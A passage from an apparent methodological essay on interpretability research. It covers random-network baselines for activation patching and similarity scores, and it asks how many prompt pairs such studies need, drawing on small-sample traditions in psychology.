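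The paper's example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and correlated the main directions of variation in its activations with whether each review was positive. Many correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but not effects that are well above chance and yet no larger than in a random network. A probe, for instance, can succeed because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

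The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit did this when measuring how similar the activations of two models are. A standard similarity score was 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained models and 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained ones. A second score, which compares nearest neighbors, was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. A high standard score would therefore have been poor evidence that training had made the models alike.

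Repeating an activation transplant sweep on a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone. For example, replacing the residual stream at every token of a layer gives full transfer even in an untrained network, so that result reflects the architecture. However, the source and target runs of an untrained network may barely differ, which makes normalized effects for single pairs unreliable.

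*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction a low bar, because a finding can beat a random network and still be wrong. The explanation may fit the network poorly, the measurement may not match the claim, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. More prompts mainly reduce sampling error, so they don't fix these problems. Redundant routes through a network make patching especially vulnerable to competing explanations.

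If a patch changed an answer from Rome to Paris, that effect is real despite such artifacts. The false positive arises when a researcher treats the change as proof of one particular mechanism. A study can pass all seven checks and be evidential for the effect it measured while its explanation of that effect remains a hypothesis.

Several proposals would make such gaps easier to see. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, report its remaining error and uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives such as random networks. Méloux and colleagues want papers to report circuit stability routinely, and they tentatively suggest a minimum mean overlap of 0.8. Medicine has shared checklists for this purpose, such as CONSORT 2025 for randomized trials and SPIRIT 2025 for trial protocols. Patra and Jha link the choice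 of statistical method to these checklists, and a patching checklist could similarly cover sampling units, thresholds and controls.

### Are a few exactly measured pairs enough?

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend experimental psychology's long tradition of studies with very few participants. Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and papers on vision often report data from two or three observers. Each observer completes a very large number of trials, and the researcher analyzes each observer's data separately, so every additional observer is a replication. Smith and Little argue that precise measurement, quantitative theories and control of error often matter more than the number of participants. They admit that the famous early studies are the ones that survived, so those studies do not prove that small designs are generally reliable.

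Patching seems well suited to this approach because its measurements are nearly exact. A researcher could predict that the normalized effect rises from near 0 to near 1 between layers 15 and 20, then test the whole curve on each of five pairs. Five matching curves would support the theory better than one significant average, because each curve could have differed from the prediction in many ways. Smith and Little also ask what a population average means when nobody has defined the population precisely, which is a fair question to ask about many sets of handwritten prompts.

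But thousands of trials help because they average out the noise in an observer's responses, and a patch has almost no such noise. Measuring the same prompt pair at more layers therefore gives more detail about that pair but no information about others. Smith and Little also quote the vision scientist John Ross, who says small samples succeed partly because observers differ little from one another. Prompt pairs can differ widely, as Méloux and colleagues found for edges in GPT-2 small, so five of them may give only a rough estimate of an effect's size.

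The analogy works better if the model is the observer and the prompts are the trials. A small design then has one or two models, each tested on hundreds of prompts. Smith and Little's argument therefore supports using few models, but not few prompts, unless a pilot of reasonable size shows that the effect barely varies from prompt to prompt.

### Do cheap prompts leave no excuse for small samples?

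Psychologists face a similar question about sample size when they study rare groups or use expensive methods. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on power analysis, argues that cost does not excuse underpowered studies, because they add little knowledge.

Small samples are even harder to justify in patching, because a run on a short prompt takes very little compute. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why models use a word after being told to avoid it, patched 250 prompts. It drew 50 at random from each of five groups, with equal numbers of failures and successes where possible. This balance helps in comparing failures with successes, but an unweighted average over the 250 prompts would not describe ordinary prompts, where failures may be much rarer.

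Suitable pairs can be scarce, even though runs may take little compute. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studies questions about cause and effect whose correct answers contradict common sense. For one patching experiment, it used the 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. It paired each with one of 41 common-sense questions that the model had answered correctly. In 40 of the 42 pairs, the two questions had the same causal structure.

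If these pairs are independent, the study has 80% power to detect a standardized effect of about 0.44 (arithmetic), which is enough for many purposes. The location of the patch is a bigger problem than the sample size. The experiment overwrote the last token's state at the model's last layer, which, as with the JSON transplant, may have guaranteed the result however many questions the study used.

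Filtering for correct answers usually requires more candidate pairs. If 30% of pairs survive the filter, getting 34 usable pairs takes about 115 candidates. A prompt generator can easily supply these for simple tasks, but writing 115 careful pairs by hand is a lot of work. For some tasks, the model may answer correctly too rarely to make collecting enough pairs feasible.

Long agent runs are a better reason for a small sample, since one run can involve many model calls and its sampled steps add noise. Even then the cost may be modest; Pinto estimates $205. Cárdenas Piepereit says slow hardware limited the number of trials. That explains why there were only 30 per model pair, but not why they covered only 10 questions when 20 held-out ones were available. Using all 20 with fewer seeds would have given more independent units for the same number of runs.

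When a generator can produce short prompts, the extra compute and time are rarely a good reason to stop at ten pairs. When suitable pairs or long runs are scarce, a small study may still be worth doing, but the scarcity does not make its evidence any stronger. The researcher should limit the claim to the kind of prompts the study covered.
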